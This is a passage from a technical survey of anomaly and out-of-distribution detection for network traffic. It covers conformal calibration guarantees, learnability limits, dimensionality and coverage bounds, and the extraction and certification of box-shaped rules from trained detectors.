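The false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. In nine out of ten calibration sets the rate is between about 0.5 and 1.6 percent, and in 46 percent of them it is above 1 percent. On a computer network with ten million normal flows a day, an unlucky set could cause 160,000 false alarms every day, instead of 100,000, until someone recalibrated. With about 10,000 calibration inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 percentage points.

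Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a stronger guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set the certifier has. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, the false-alarm rate is at most t at every threshold t simultaneously. They get this guarantee by replacing each p-value with a larger one. The false-alarm rate at an unadjusted p-value of i/(n + 1) is distributed like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. They calculate upper limits b₁, …, bₙ so that, with probability 1 − δ, all n ordered numbers fall within their limits, and then report bᵢ instead of i/(n + 1).

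With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. Small p-values need to stay small because they lead to flags. A cruder method that adds the same constant to every p-value would turn 0.001 into about 0.04, so no input could be flagged at the 1 percent level.

A certificate with one fixed threshold needs less. If the certifier sets the threshold at the fifth-largest of the 999 calibration scores instead of the tenth-largest, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 995) distribution, so the certifier can state that the rate is at most 1 percent, with 97 percent confidence. This threshold also enlarges the normal region, which lets more abnormal inputs through.

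Sharing a calibration set also causes errors when p-values for many inputs are combined, because an unusually low threshold makes them all too small together. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a whole batch is normal, can then reject normal batches far too often. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent wrongly rejects a normal batch about 20 percent of the time.

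They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works. It chooses which inputs in a batch to flag so that, on average, at most a chosen share of the flags are false. Operators often care about this share because, when attacks are rare, a 1 percent false-alarm rate can still mean that nearly all alarms are false. But the procedure needs very small p-values. With ten million flows, 999 calibration scores and a limit of 10 percent false flags, it flags nothing unless it can flag at least 100,000 flows.

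### Abnormal inputs that pass

None of these guarantees limits how many abnormal inputs the test misses. If someone replaces the score with a random number, the conformal proof still holds and the false-alarm rate is still 1 percent, but the test catches only 1 percent of attacks. A p-value above 0.01 is therefore no evidence that an input is normal, and a p-value of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30 percent chance that it is.

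The false-alarm guarantee is also an average over all normal inputs. If 3 percent of normal flows are nightly backups and the test flags 30 percent of those, it can still meet the 1 percent target by flagging only 0.1 percent of everything else. That test would work poorly for an operator who relies on backups. If normal traffic changes after calibration, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds, unless the operator has a sound way to update the threshold during use.

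It is natural to ask whether a better algorithm, given enough normal data, could also control the missed abnormal inputs.

### Can normal data teach a detector to recognise abnormal inputs?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in general the answer is no. In the simplest version of their setting, a share π of the inputs a detector meets in use is abnormal, and its risk is

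(1 − π) × share of normal inputs flagged + π × share of abnormal inputs accepted

The algorithm receives only normal examples and selects a detector from a family, such as all networks of a given architecture. The problem is learnable if the algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in the family as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions under consideration.

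If every pair is allowed, the problem is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice, because normal and abnormal inputs can overlap. In the extreme case, they have the same distribution, say uniform on an interval. When π is 0.1, the best detector accepts everything and has risk 0.1. When π is 0.9, the best detector flags everything, also with risk 0.1. The normal sample looks the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which detector to choose. More generally, an algorithm's expected risk is linear in π, because it picks its detector without knowing π. It can approach the lowest achievable risk for every π only if that risk is also linear in π, which is usually not true when the inputs overlap.

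Fang and colleagues show that the problem remains even when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, provided that each input is flagged by at least one detector in the family, the number of inputs a detector can accept is unlimited, and the family has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and a finite value normally makes ordinary classification learnable. Rule sets of at most 20 boxes over real-valued features satisfy all three conditions, so extracting such rules does not avoid the theorem.

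Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result. They show that even an algorithm that can choose any detector and take any number of samples before stopping cannot succeed for every non-overlapping pair, and that no learning rule can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) for all such pairs. If one input in ten is abnormal, that limit is 0.09, while a detector that accepts everything already achieves 0.10. They also refute a conjecture from the 2022 paper that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the family contains a perfect detector. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, and a learner cannot tell from normal examples which number to reject.

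Garov and Chaudhuri also show which assumptions make the problem solvable. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every allowed pair, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but the number of samples needed depends on the unknown distribution.

- If every abnormal input is more than a known distance τ from all normal ones, a union of balls of radius τ around the samples works. This is the nearest-neighbour test with k = 1. It never accepts an abnormal input, and as samples accumulate it accepts nearly all normal ones. One sample size is enough only if the normal region also has a known maximum diameter.
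- If the supports are disjoint and the density of either the normal or the abnormal inputs cannot change faster than a known rate, the problem is again learnable, with the same condition on diameter for a fixed sample size. A density threshold works when the limit applies to normal inputs, and small balls around the samples work when it applies to abnormal ones.
- If the normal region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and normal inputs have a density, the convex hull of the samples eventually works, but no fixed sample size is enough in two or more dimensions.

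The last case shows why a density matters. Suppose nearly all normal inputs lie exactly on a circle and the rest are spread inside it. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it excludes nearly all future normal inputs.

These results are encouraging for image benchmarks, where normal and foreign pictures often differ a lot, and they may explain why detectors do better in practice than the impossibility theorems suggest. They help less against attackers, because the gap τ is an assumption about abnormal inputs that no sample of normal inputs can confirm. An attacker who knows the features can try to shape traffic until it lies within τ of an ordinary flow.

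In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of setting a threshold doesn't avoid them. They also proved that learning is possible when normal and abnormal data don't overlap and there are only finitely many possible inputs, provided that the family of detectors contains practically every conceivable one. Network features recorded as whole numbers technically make the number of inputs finite, but eight features with 1,000 values each give 10²⁴ possible inputs. In another positive result, the normal data can come from only finitely many distributions. Learning then succeeds exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single detector can be close to the best on the normal data and on every abnormal distribution that might accompany it.

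### Which test works on which data

No test can be best for all data, so the choice has to rest on experiments with similar data. For flow records and other tabular data, the most relevant recent evidence is the comparison by Kim and colleagues on 47 datasets, which favoured the normalising flow, a density model. Most other recent comparisons use images.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on as few as 500 images of handwritten digits and tested them on four collections of other kinds of images, including clothing and characters from other alphabets. The nearest-neighbour scores measure distance between logits, the numbers a classifier computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. The Bayesian version averages the logits over 500 networks sampled from those that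 plausibly fit the data, and also checks whether an input is clearly closer to one class than to the others. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four collections.

| Score | 500 training images | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the classifier's prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Bayesian nearest-neighbour score | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

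With 500 images, the classifier's own uncertainty was worse than guessing. Its AUROC on characters from other alphabets was 0.15, so the network was usually more confident about those than about digits. The distance test worked much better with the same network. The methods differed much less on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. With 5,000 training images, the classifier's own uncertainty averaged 0.90 and the best Bayesian score averaged 0.93. Pretraining may therefore matter more than the choice of test, though pretrained networks are seldom available for ordinary tabular data.

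Distance and classifier confidence also fail on different inputs. Udayangani and colleagues point out that confidence is useful near the boundary between classes but can be very high for inputs far from all training data, where distance works well. They multiply a classifier's score by one based on local intrinsic dimension, which improved the detection of unexpected objects in road scenes.

Irrelevant features make Mahalanobis tests on network features less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues restricted the test to the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet pictures from a particular foreign collection, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But the combinations that helped with one foreign collection made the test worse on others. A certifier who has only normal data cannot make that selection, which is a practical example of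 the impossibility result.

The Mahalanobis test is also weak when data is scarce, because it must estimate a full covariance matrix. With eight features, the matrix has 36 distinct entries, which 500 examples are enough to estimate, but with 100 features it has 5,050. A nearest-neighbour test doesn't need this matrix, so it seems safer when there are few examples and many features.

Calibration also uses up scarce data. A conformal test at the 1 percent level needs at least 99 calibration inputs. With fewer, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01, so the test never flags anything. With 99, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and about one calibration set in twenty gives a false-alarm rate above 3 percent. Someone with 500 normal examples might do better to accept a 5 percent false-alarm level and set aside 199 of them for calibration. The threshold is then the tenth-largest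 score, and the rate will usually lie between about 3 and 8 percent.

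## What a finite sample covers in many dimensions

A conformal threshold set on 999 flows has the same false-alarm guarantee whether each flow has eight features or eighty. The guarantee limits the probability that a future normal input will be wrongly flagged. A rule, however, is meant to hold at every point in its box, and a sample can support it directly only if every point in the box is close to some example. The number of examples this requires grows exponentially with the number of features, so a sample large enough to set the threshold can be far too small to support the rule.

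### Coming close to every point

If each of d features is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube. The covering number of a region is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it. If distance means the largest difference in any single feature, a ball of radius 0.05 is a small cube with sides of 0.1. Covering the possible inputs takes 10 of these small cubes for one feature, 100 for two, and 10^d for d features, so ten features need ten billion. Fewer would not be enough, because each small cube has a volume of 0.1^d and the volumes must add up to at least 1.

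Random samples do worse than a grid because later draws mostly land in cells that earlier draws have already hit. It takes about 230 billion uniform draws to hit all ten billion cells, and far more if the draws cluster, as normal traffic does. With a million samples, at most 0.01 percent of the cube lies within 0.05 of a sample. With 80 features, even splitting each feature's range in half gives about 10²⁴ cells.

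Mao and Xu (2026) point out in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that coverage depends on more than the number of features. A single feature that runs from 0 to a billion needs as many cells of side 0.1 as the ten-feature cube does. With sides of 0.5, only 1,024 cells cover the ten-feature cube. How large the cells can be depends on how fast the network's output can change between samples.

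### Bounding the probability of failure

A certifier who only wants to bound how often a rule fails on normal inputs needs far fewer examples. Suppose the inputs on which it fails have a total probability of more than ε. One random draw misses them with probability below 1 − ε, so n independent draws all miss them with probability below

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

The right-hand side is at most δ when n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For a failure rate of 0.1 percent and 95 percent confidence, this gives ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000 draws without a failure.

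This formula does not depend on the number of features or the shape of the failing region. In the ten-feature cube, 3,000 draws land in at most 3,000 of the ten billion cells. The network could fail in every other cell and the bound would still be correct, as long as normal inputs rarely fall in those cells.

The same formula applies to both mass coverage and agreement. For agreement, only inputs that match the rule count as draws. If a rule matches 2 percent of normal traffic, the certifier needs about 150,000 flows to collect 3,000 draws. Testing many rules on the same draws requires a correction.

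If the test finds one failure, the certifier can still bound the failure rate. The standard method, described in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026), is to find the largest failure rate at which the probability of seeing so few failures is at least δ. With one failure in 3,000 draws instead of none, the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.16 percent. To get back to 0.10 percent, the certifier needs about 4,700 draws with no more than one failure.

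They also warn against counting the failures first and then quoting a conformal guarantee at the matching error level, because conformal guarantees require the level to be chosen in advance. The guarantees can be made to hold for every possible count at once, but the resulting bound is always looser than the standard one.

### The smallest box around a sample

The simplest rule for describing normal data is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each feature in the sample. The previous formula doesn't apply because we use the same draws to build the box and to certify it. The number of features matters again, but only mildly.

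For each feature, mark off a strip at the top of its range that holds a share ε/(2d) of normal inputs, and another at the bottom. If at least one draw lands in each of these 2d strips, the box reaches into all of them, and the inputs it leaves out have a total probability of at most 2d × ε/(2d) = ε. A given strip stays empty with probability at most e^(−nε/(2d)). The chance that any strip stays empty is at most 2d times that, which is no more than δ when

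n ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

The lecture notes *COS 511* (Schapire and Lai, 2014) use this kind of argument for rectangles. *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (Devonport and Arcak, 2019) applies it to the states that a system such as a braking car can reach. With 80 features, ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the formula gives 16,000 × ln(3,200), or about 129,000 examples, compared with about 9,200 for eight features.

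If one of n + 1 normal inputs is set aside at random, it falls outside the box around the others only if it alone has the highest or lowest value of some feature. With d features, at most 2d of the inputs can meet this condition, so the probability is at most 2d/(n + 1). For 80 features and n = 15,999, this bound is 1 percent. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives the same kind of bound for a wide class of optimisation problems and connects it to conformal prediction.

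That figure is an average over samples. For a guarantee with 95 percent confidence, the certifier can use a theorem that Dietrich and colleagues quote from control engineering. The theorem treats the box as the solution of an optimisation problem with 2d unknowns, two limits per feature. By my calculation, it reduces the requirement from 129,000 examples to about 18,100. With 129,000 examples, the certifier can instead claim that the box leaves out at most 0.14 percent of normal inputs.

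All of these bounds concern normal inputs left outside the box. They don't limit what else the box includes, such as combinations of extreme values that never occur together, and they don't guarantee that the box contains every normal input. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for studying how far users can control generative models, describes Devonport and Arcak's box as guaranteed to contain the true reachable set with probability 1 − δ, but the theorem guarantees only that, with that probability, the box contains at least 1 − ε of the probability mass.

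The two sharper bounds also require the certifier to use the box exactly as the sample gives it, or a larger one. If an engineer trims outliers or tightens a limit, those bounds no longer apply as stated. Testing the finished box on fresh draws is then easier, and 300 draws without a failure are enough for the 1 percent claim, however many features there are.

### Densities and distances

Containment needs a normal region as well as a box, and estimating one from a density gets much harder as features are added. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, review a classical result by Stone on estimating an unknown function from m samples. If s measures how smooth the function is (roughly, how many well-behaved derivatives it has), the worst-case mean squared error of even the best method shrinks like

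m^(−2s/(2s + d))

Density estimation follows the same rate. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.4 times as much data for one feature, 8 times for eight features and two million times for 80. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples are enough for a typical error of 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01) with up to about four features.

When a density is estimated badly, calibration corrects the share of normal inputs that its region excludes, but not the region's shape. A proof that a rule stays inside the fitted model's region may then provide little information about where normal inputs occur.

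Distance-based tests have a related problem. The squared distance between two inputs from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions averages 2d, and the distance has a standard deviation of about 1 whatever d is. Distances are around 4 with eight features and around 12.6 with 80, so with 80 features nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. Even with 100,000 examples, a typical new input's nearest neighbour in 80 dimensions is about 9 away.

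Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar state that this effect requires the sample size to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of features. An exponentially large sample would restore close neighbours, but, as noted above, collecting one is impossible. Their calculation also assumes independent features. Strongly correlated features behave like a smaller number of independent ones, which is one reason nearest-neighbour tests can still work on real data.

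### New inputs and the convex hull

People often say that a network is reliable when it interpolates between training examples and unreliable when it extrapolates beyond them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define these terms using the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A prediction is interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and extrapolation otherwise. They argue that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

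According to a theorem about points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball, as d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of a sample unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. In 80 dimensions, that is about 14 billion points. The smallest box around 129,000 such points holds at least 99 percent of new ones with high confidence, while the convex hull of the same points holds almost none.

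Real images behave similarly. The researchers took test images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet, kept only some of the pixels, and checked how many images lay inside the hull of the training set. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixels and was negligible long before they used full images. They then repeated the check on random selections from the 512 features of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

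| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Since networks do very well on such test images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is no sign of poor performance.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He took networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained an autoencoder to compress the activity of their last hidden layer, which had 128 units, into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. When he fed the reconstruction to the rest of the network, four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test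 images lay inside the hull of the training images.

Both findings can be true because whether a point is inside the hull depends on the coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot gives an example with two neurons that respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at a different value. On the original line, a test point between two training points is inside their hull. In the plane of the two neurons' activities, the line becomes a curve and the hull is the straight segment joining the two training points, so the test point is outside it.

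His more useful result for a certifier is that distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than hull membership did. He compressed the activity to 16 numbers, which put about half the test images inside the hull and let him compare them with the images outside. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. The pattern was less consistent for the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.

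*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) adds that the closeness of two inputs should be measured by comparing how the network's output for each would respond to small changes in the weights. A network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones did best on the printed digits that were close to the training data by this measure.

For tabular data, the hull seems to matter somewhat more. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) compared F1 scores for test points inside and outside the hull on 109 datasets. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is at most 1. Random forests scored 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, support vector machines 0.85 and 0.76, and logistic regression 0.82 and 0.78. The number of features had little effect on overall test scores, except for a moderate decline with support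 vector machines.

That result is consistent with the exponential growth of covering numbers. All the test points came from the same datasets as the training points, so the scores measure how a model performs on inputs like those in the datasets, not how it behaves in the rest of a box.

A certifier could still define the normal region as the hull, since a linear program can quickly check whether a point lies inside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces this use with neural networks to 1994, but warns that the hull may be too restrictive in high dimensions and discusses widening it. With 80 features, the hull would probably reject most normal traffic unless it were widened.

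### When the data have few dimensions

Data with 80 features may lie on or near a surface that k coordinates can describe, where k, the intrinsic dimension, is much smaller than 80. The covering number for balls of radius r then grows roughly as (1/r)ᵏ, so data with four intrinsic dimensions might need tens of thousands of cells instead of 10⁸⁰.

A new point can be close to a sampled point without lying in the sample's convex hull. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the sample needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. But covering a curve of length 10 takes only about 100 balls of radius 0.05. A low intrinsic dimension can therefore make it easier to have examples near new points, even when almost all of those points are outside the hull.

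The argument assumes that the data stay near the surface and that the surface is not too large or too folded, since a long enough curve can wind close to every point of a cube. We can estimate an intrinsic dimension from the sample, but we can't rule out rare inputs that leave the surface. The dimension may also not be very low. In the 109 tabular datasets, Barbiero and colleagues counted how many principal components (the directions in which data vary most) were needed to explain 90 percent of the variance. On average, this was 63 percent of the number of features. At that ratio, 80 features would leave about 50 dimensions, although a curved surface could have fewer.

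The biggest obstacle for extracted rules is that a box doesn't follow the surface the samples lie on. Suppose three features are forward bytes, backward bytes and total bytes. In every real flow the third is the sum of the first two, so all samples lie on a plane. A box that allows a range for each feature consists almost entirely of points off that plane. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls a prediction hyperpolation if the input is outside the flat space that the samples span, and extrapolation if the input is in that space but outside the samples' convex hull. No sample shows how the network responds when total bytes change and the other two features don't.

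The certifier can fix this example by dropping the third feature and computing it from the other two, or by adding the equation to the rule's condition. Neither fix is as simple for a curved surface that only an autoencoder describes. A low intrinsic dimension therefore helps with claims about inputs on the surface but does little for claims about a whole box.

### A limit on how fast the output changes

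A sampled point tells us about its surroundings if the network's output can't change too quickly. A function N has Lipschitz constant L if

|N(x) − N(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

for all x and y. If the output at a sampled point is above a decision threshold by a margin g, it can't fall below the threshold anywhere within distance g/L.

Suppose a network has one hidden ReLU layer and takes two features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It outputs a score and classifies an input as normal if the score is at least 0. Distance again means the largest difference in any feature. The absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to at most 2.5, and the absolute weights into the output sum to 2. If every feature changes by at most r, each hidden unit changes by at most 2.5r, because ReLU never enlarges a difference. The score then changes by at most 2 × 2.5r = 5r, so L = 5.

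The rule to check is a box with sides of 0.4 and 0.6. We can divide it into six squares with sides of 0.2 and run the network at the centre of each. Every point in the box is within 0.1 of a centre in each coordinate, so its score differs from that centre's score by at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If all six centres score at least 0.5, every point in the box scores at least 0, and the network agrees with the rule throughout the box.

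With L = 50 instead of 5, the squares would need sides of 0.02 and the check would take 600 evaluations. Adding features increases the number of evaluations much more. At L = 5, a box with eight features and sides of 0.6 needs 3⁸, or 6,561, evaluations, but a box with 80 such features would need about 10³⁸. A Lipschitz bound makes it possible to cover a box at a known resolution, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of features. Boxes that reach the decision boundary are also hard to cover, because the margin there shrinks to zero and the cells have to shrink with it.

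The six points in the example need not come from normal traffic. The certifier can run the network on any input, so it can check the network's outputs even when data is scarce. It can check a detector's score the same way if the score has a known Lipschitz constant on the box. Real samples are necessary for claims about the world, such as whether normal flows occur in some part of the box or whether flows there are harmless.

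For a network, the certifier can calculate a valid L from the weights, as above, although multiplying the limits for many layers often gives a value far larger than the true one. For the density of real traffic, or the boundary between benign and malicious flows, the certifier has to assume L. The steepest change between sampled points gives only a lower limit on L, since the function might have a narrow spike between them.

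Stronger assumptions can justify predictions even outside the sampled region. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. It derives explicit error rates for polynomials and neural networks on test data beyond the training distribution. The smoother the function, the further the test data can extend. Such smoothness is plausible for many physical simulations, where an engineer may be able to derive it from the equations, but it is much harder to defend for network traffic, where changing one port number can change the kind of connection.

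## Extracting rules that describe the normal region

Anyone who has a trained network can run it on any input, so many extraction methods make up for small samples by generating artificial inputs, querying the network by running it on each one, and fitting rules to the outputs. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) takes this approach, treating extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network's outputs are the labels.

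### Where the queries fall

Suppose a detector accepts a flow only if each of eight features lies in a certain 30 percent of its range. A query drawn uniformly from the whole input space lands in the accepted region with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007 percent. The detector accepts fewer than one in 10,000 such queries on average, so a rule set that rejects everything agrees with it almost perfectly. Queries drawn from normal traffic cause the opposite problem. If the detector accepts 99 percent of normal flows, a rule set that accepts everything has a fidelity of 99 percent on them.

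This second problem arises when a detector is trained only on normal data, because the sample contains hardly any flows that the detector flags. Li and colleagues tested several older extraction methods under this restriction. One method trains a decision tree to imitate the detector's scores. For an isolation forest on CIC-IDS2017, a benchmark of recorded traffic, the tree accepted practically all flows, including the attacks. Another method generates extra inputs for the detector to label, and its fidelity ranged from 0.14 to 0.98 depending on the detector and dataset. Imitation trees also missed many attacks in the *Genos* experiments.

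The most informative queries lie near the edge of the accepted region, on both sides. They should be inputs that could occur, because the detector's outputs for impossible flows, such as those with inconsistent byte counts, can also move a rule's limits.

### A tree that splits on the detector's score

Li and colleagues' method needs only normal training data, a threshold φ and a detector f that it can query. The detector flags x when f(x) < φ.

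Normal traffic usually comes in several kinds, since one server may handle web pages, email and database requests. A single box around all of them would include the empty space between them, so the method first cuts the input space into pieces with a decision tree. An ordinary tree chooses cuts that separate labelled classes, but this one has no labels and uses the detector's scores instead. For a set N of training flows at a node, let p be their average score and let I(N) = 2p(1 − p). The tree picks the feature and cut that maximise

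I(N) − w₁ · I(N₁) − w₂ · I(N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the flows on the two sides of the cut and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of N. Because p is the weighted average of the two sides' averages p₁ and p₂, this simplifies to

2 · [w₁(p₁ − p)² + w₂(p₂ − p)²]

so the tree looks for cuts that separate high scores from low ones. If half the flows at a node score 0.9 and half score 0.5, a cut that separates them gains 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. A cut that leaves the same mixture on both sides gains nothing. Splitting stops when a node contains a single flow, when all the scores at a node are nearly equal, or when the tree reaches a maximum depth. A depth of 15 worked best.

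The tree assumes that flows with similar scores are of the same kind. This doesn't follow from the justification for the criterion, which is that flows of the same kind get similar scores. In the earlier example, normal flows form two patches, one with packet lengths from 200 to 600 bytes and the other from 900 to 1,300. If the detector gives both patches about the same score, a cut through the gap doesn't improve the criterion, so the tree stops splitting. The box around that leaf then runs from 200 to 1,300 bytes and includes the gap.

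### Moving the limits outward

For each leaf, the method draws the smallest box around the training flows that the detector accepts. This box is probably too tight, because future normal flows will exceed some of the sample's extremes. A search therefore tries to push the limits out to where the detector starts flagging. It handles one feature at a time:

1. Place a few points at random on the two faces of the box where the feature has its lowest and highest value. Six to eight points worked best.
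2. Around each of them, draw more points from a Gaussian whose spread depends on the widths of the box, and keep only those that lie outside the box in this feature.
3. Run the detector on all the new points and keep the few with the lowest scores.
4. For each point kept, estimate how the score changes along the feature, and step from the midpoint between old and new point in the direction that lowers the score.
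5. Repeat until some point scores below φ or the search reaches its iteration limit.

If the search finds a point below φ, that point's value becomes the feature's new limit. If it runs out of iterations and the score has hardly changed, the method treats the feature as irrelevant and drops it from the rule. If the score has changed noticeably by then, the last point's value becomes the limit.

Keeping the lowest scores is cautious because it tends to find the edge of the normal region early. Dropping features is much less cautious, because the score was only found to be flat over the distance searched, yet the rule then allows any value of a dropped feature, including connections a thousand times longer than any in the sample. As with isolation forests, a certifier can fix this by adding limits for every feature.

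### What the final rule accepts

The published rule for each leaf is a disjunction. A flow must satisfy the tree's conditions for the leaf, and it must also either lie in the original box or satisfy all the new constraints:

box or (c₁ and c₂ and … and c_d)

The first alternative is redundant. Each new limit lies beyond the corresponding face of the box, so every flow in the box also satisfies all the new constraints. The rule therefore accepts exactly the extended region and can never be stricter than the plain box.

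The search doesn't prove that this region lies inside the detector's normal region, and its own queries can include a counterexample. A new upper limit has the form "x is at most v", where v is the value of x at a point that the detector flagged. That point satisfies the limit, so the rule accepts it unless the range of some other feature excludes it.

A bigger problem is that the rule can accept corners that the detector would flag. Suppose a detector accepts a flow when two non-negative features add up to at most 10, and the training flows fill the box in which each feature runs from 0 to 4. The search starts from the box's right-hand face and finds that, with the second feature near 4, the detector starts flagging flows when the first exceeds about 6. By symmetry, it finds the same limit for the second feature. The resulting rule allows both features to run from 0 to 6, so it accepts the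 point (6, 6), whose sum is 12. Each limit is reasonable on its own, but the search never tested both features at their limits together. A box has more such corners when there are more features, and in many dimensions nearly all of a box around a ball lies outside the ball.

With 80 features, a box has 160 faces, each with 79 dimensions. A few starting points per face cannot cover them, for the reasons given in the previous section. A certifier can still use the queries if the program stores them. Any stored point that scores below φ and matches the final rule refutes containment, and checking for such points requires no further runs of the detector.

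### Fidelity and a puzzling ablation

Li and colleagues tested the method on four detectors: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which encodes each input as a distribution instead of a point), a one-class SVM and an isolation forest. They trained all four on normal flows from three intrusion datasets. TON-IoT has 30 features, and the other two have 80 each. The table gives the fidelity of the extracted rules.

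| Dataset | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.9835 | 0.9620 | 0.9275 | 1.00 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.9954 | 0.8962 | 0.9929 | 0.9947 |
| TON-IoT | 0.9996 | 0.9995 | 0.9511 | 1.00 |

These are very good results for a method that uses no attack data. The worst case was the variational autoencoder on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the rules rejected 17 percent of normal flows. For the SVM on CIC-IDS2017, the rules classified practically every flow correctly but disagreed with the SVM on 7 percent of them, so the SVM must have been wrong on those flows. Such rules would be good for detection but could not be certified as agreeing with the model.

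Another experiment added attacks, labelled as normal, to the training data. Fidelity stayed above 0.99 even when attacks made up 10 percent of the data. But fidelity only measures how closely the rules agree with a detector trained on the same contaminated data, so if the detector has learned to accept those attacks, faithful rules accept them too. With 10 percent random noise instead of attacks, fidelity for the isolation forest fell to 0.51.

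To see which parts of the method matter, they removed them one at a time.

| Version | CIC-IDS2017 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and boundary search | 0.9856 | 0.9840 |
| Boundary search without the tree | 0.9735 | 0.9784 |
| Tree with plain boxes | 0.9652 | 0.0647 |

The tree adds at most about one percentage point. The search adds two points on one dataset and 92 on the other, which looks like strong evidence that plain boxes are too tight.

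But the published rule can't raise the fidelity from 0.06 to 0.98. The extended rule accepts everything the plain box accepts, so it can only correct flows that the box rejects and the detector accepts. Normal flows make up 26 percent of TON-IoT, and all four detectors separate them from attacks almost perfectly, so each detector accepts about 26 percent of flows. Correcting every flow that the box wrongly rejects would therefore raise the fidelity only to about a third.

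The score of 0.0647 is exactly the share of normal flows in a test set that contains a fifth of the normal flows and all the attacks. A rule set that accepts everything would get this score against an accurate detector, so the plain boxes in this experiment seem to have been far too loose. The search must then have made the rules stricter, which the published formula doesn't allow. Either the program or the ablation probably differs from its description. The high fidelity may well be real, but a certifier should analyse the rules that the program outputs rather than the formula in the paper.

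### Other ways to place the boxes

In *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019) train a one-class SVM and use the training examples it flags as anomalous to decide how large a box may be. They draw one box around the accepted examples and check whether it contains any flagged ones. If it does, they divide the accepted examples into two clusters and draw a box around each, increasing the number of clusters until no box contains a flagged example or the program reaches its iteration limit. One variant removes accepted examples from the process once they are in a box with no flagged examples, another keeps all of them in every round, and a third splits only the boxes that contain flagged examples. With categorical features, each combination of categories gets its own boxes.

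Barbado and colleagues say the extracted rules have 100 percent precision and argue that measuring fidelity is unnecessary. The precision holds for the examples used in the check, but the check provides little evidence about the rest of the box. In the earlier example with ν = 0.01, the SVM flags at most 100 of its 10,000 training examples, and only these can show that a box has grown too large. The paper's stability measure partly addresses this by generating artificial points near representative examples and checking whether the rules and the SVM agree on them.

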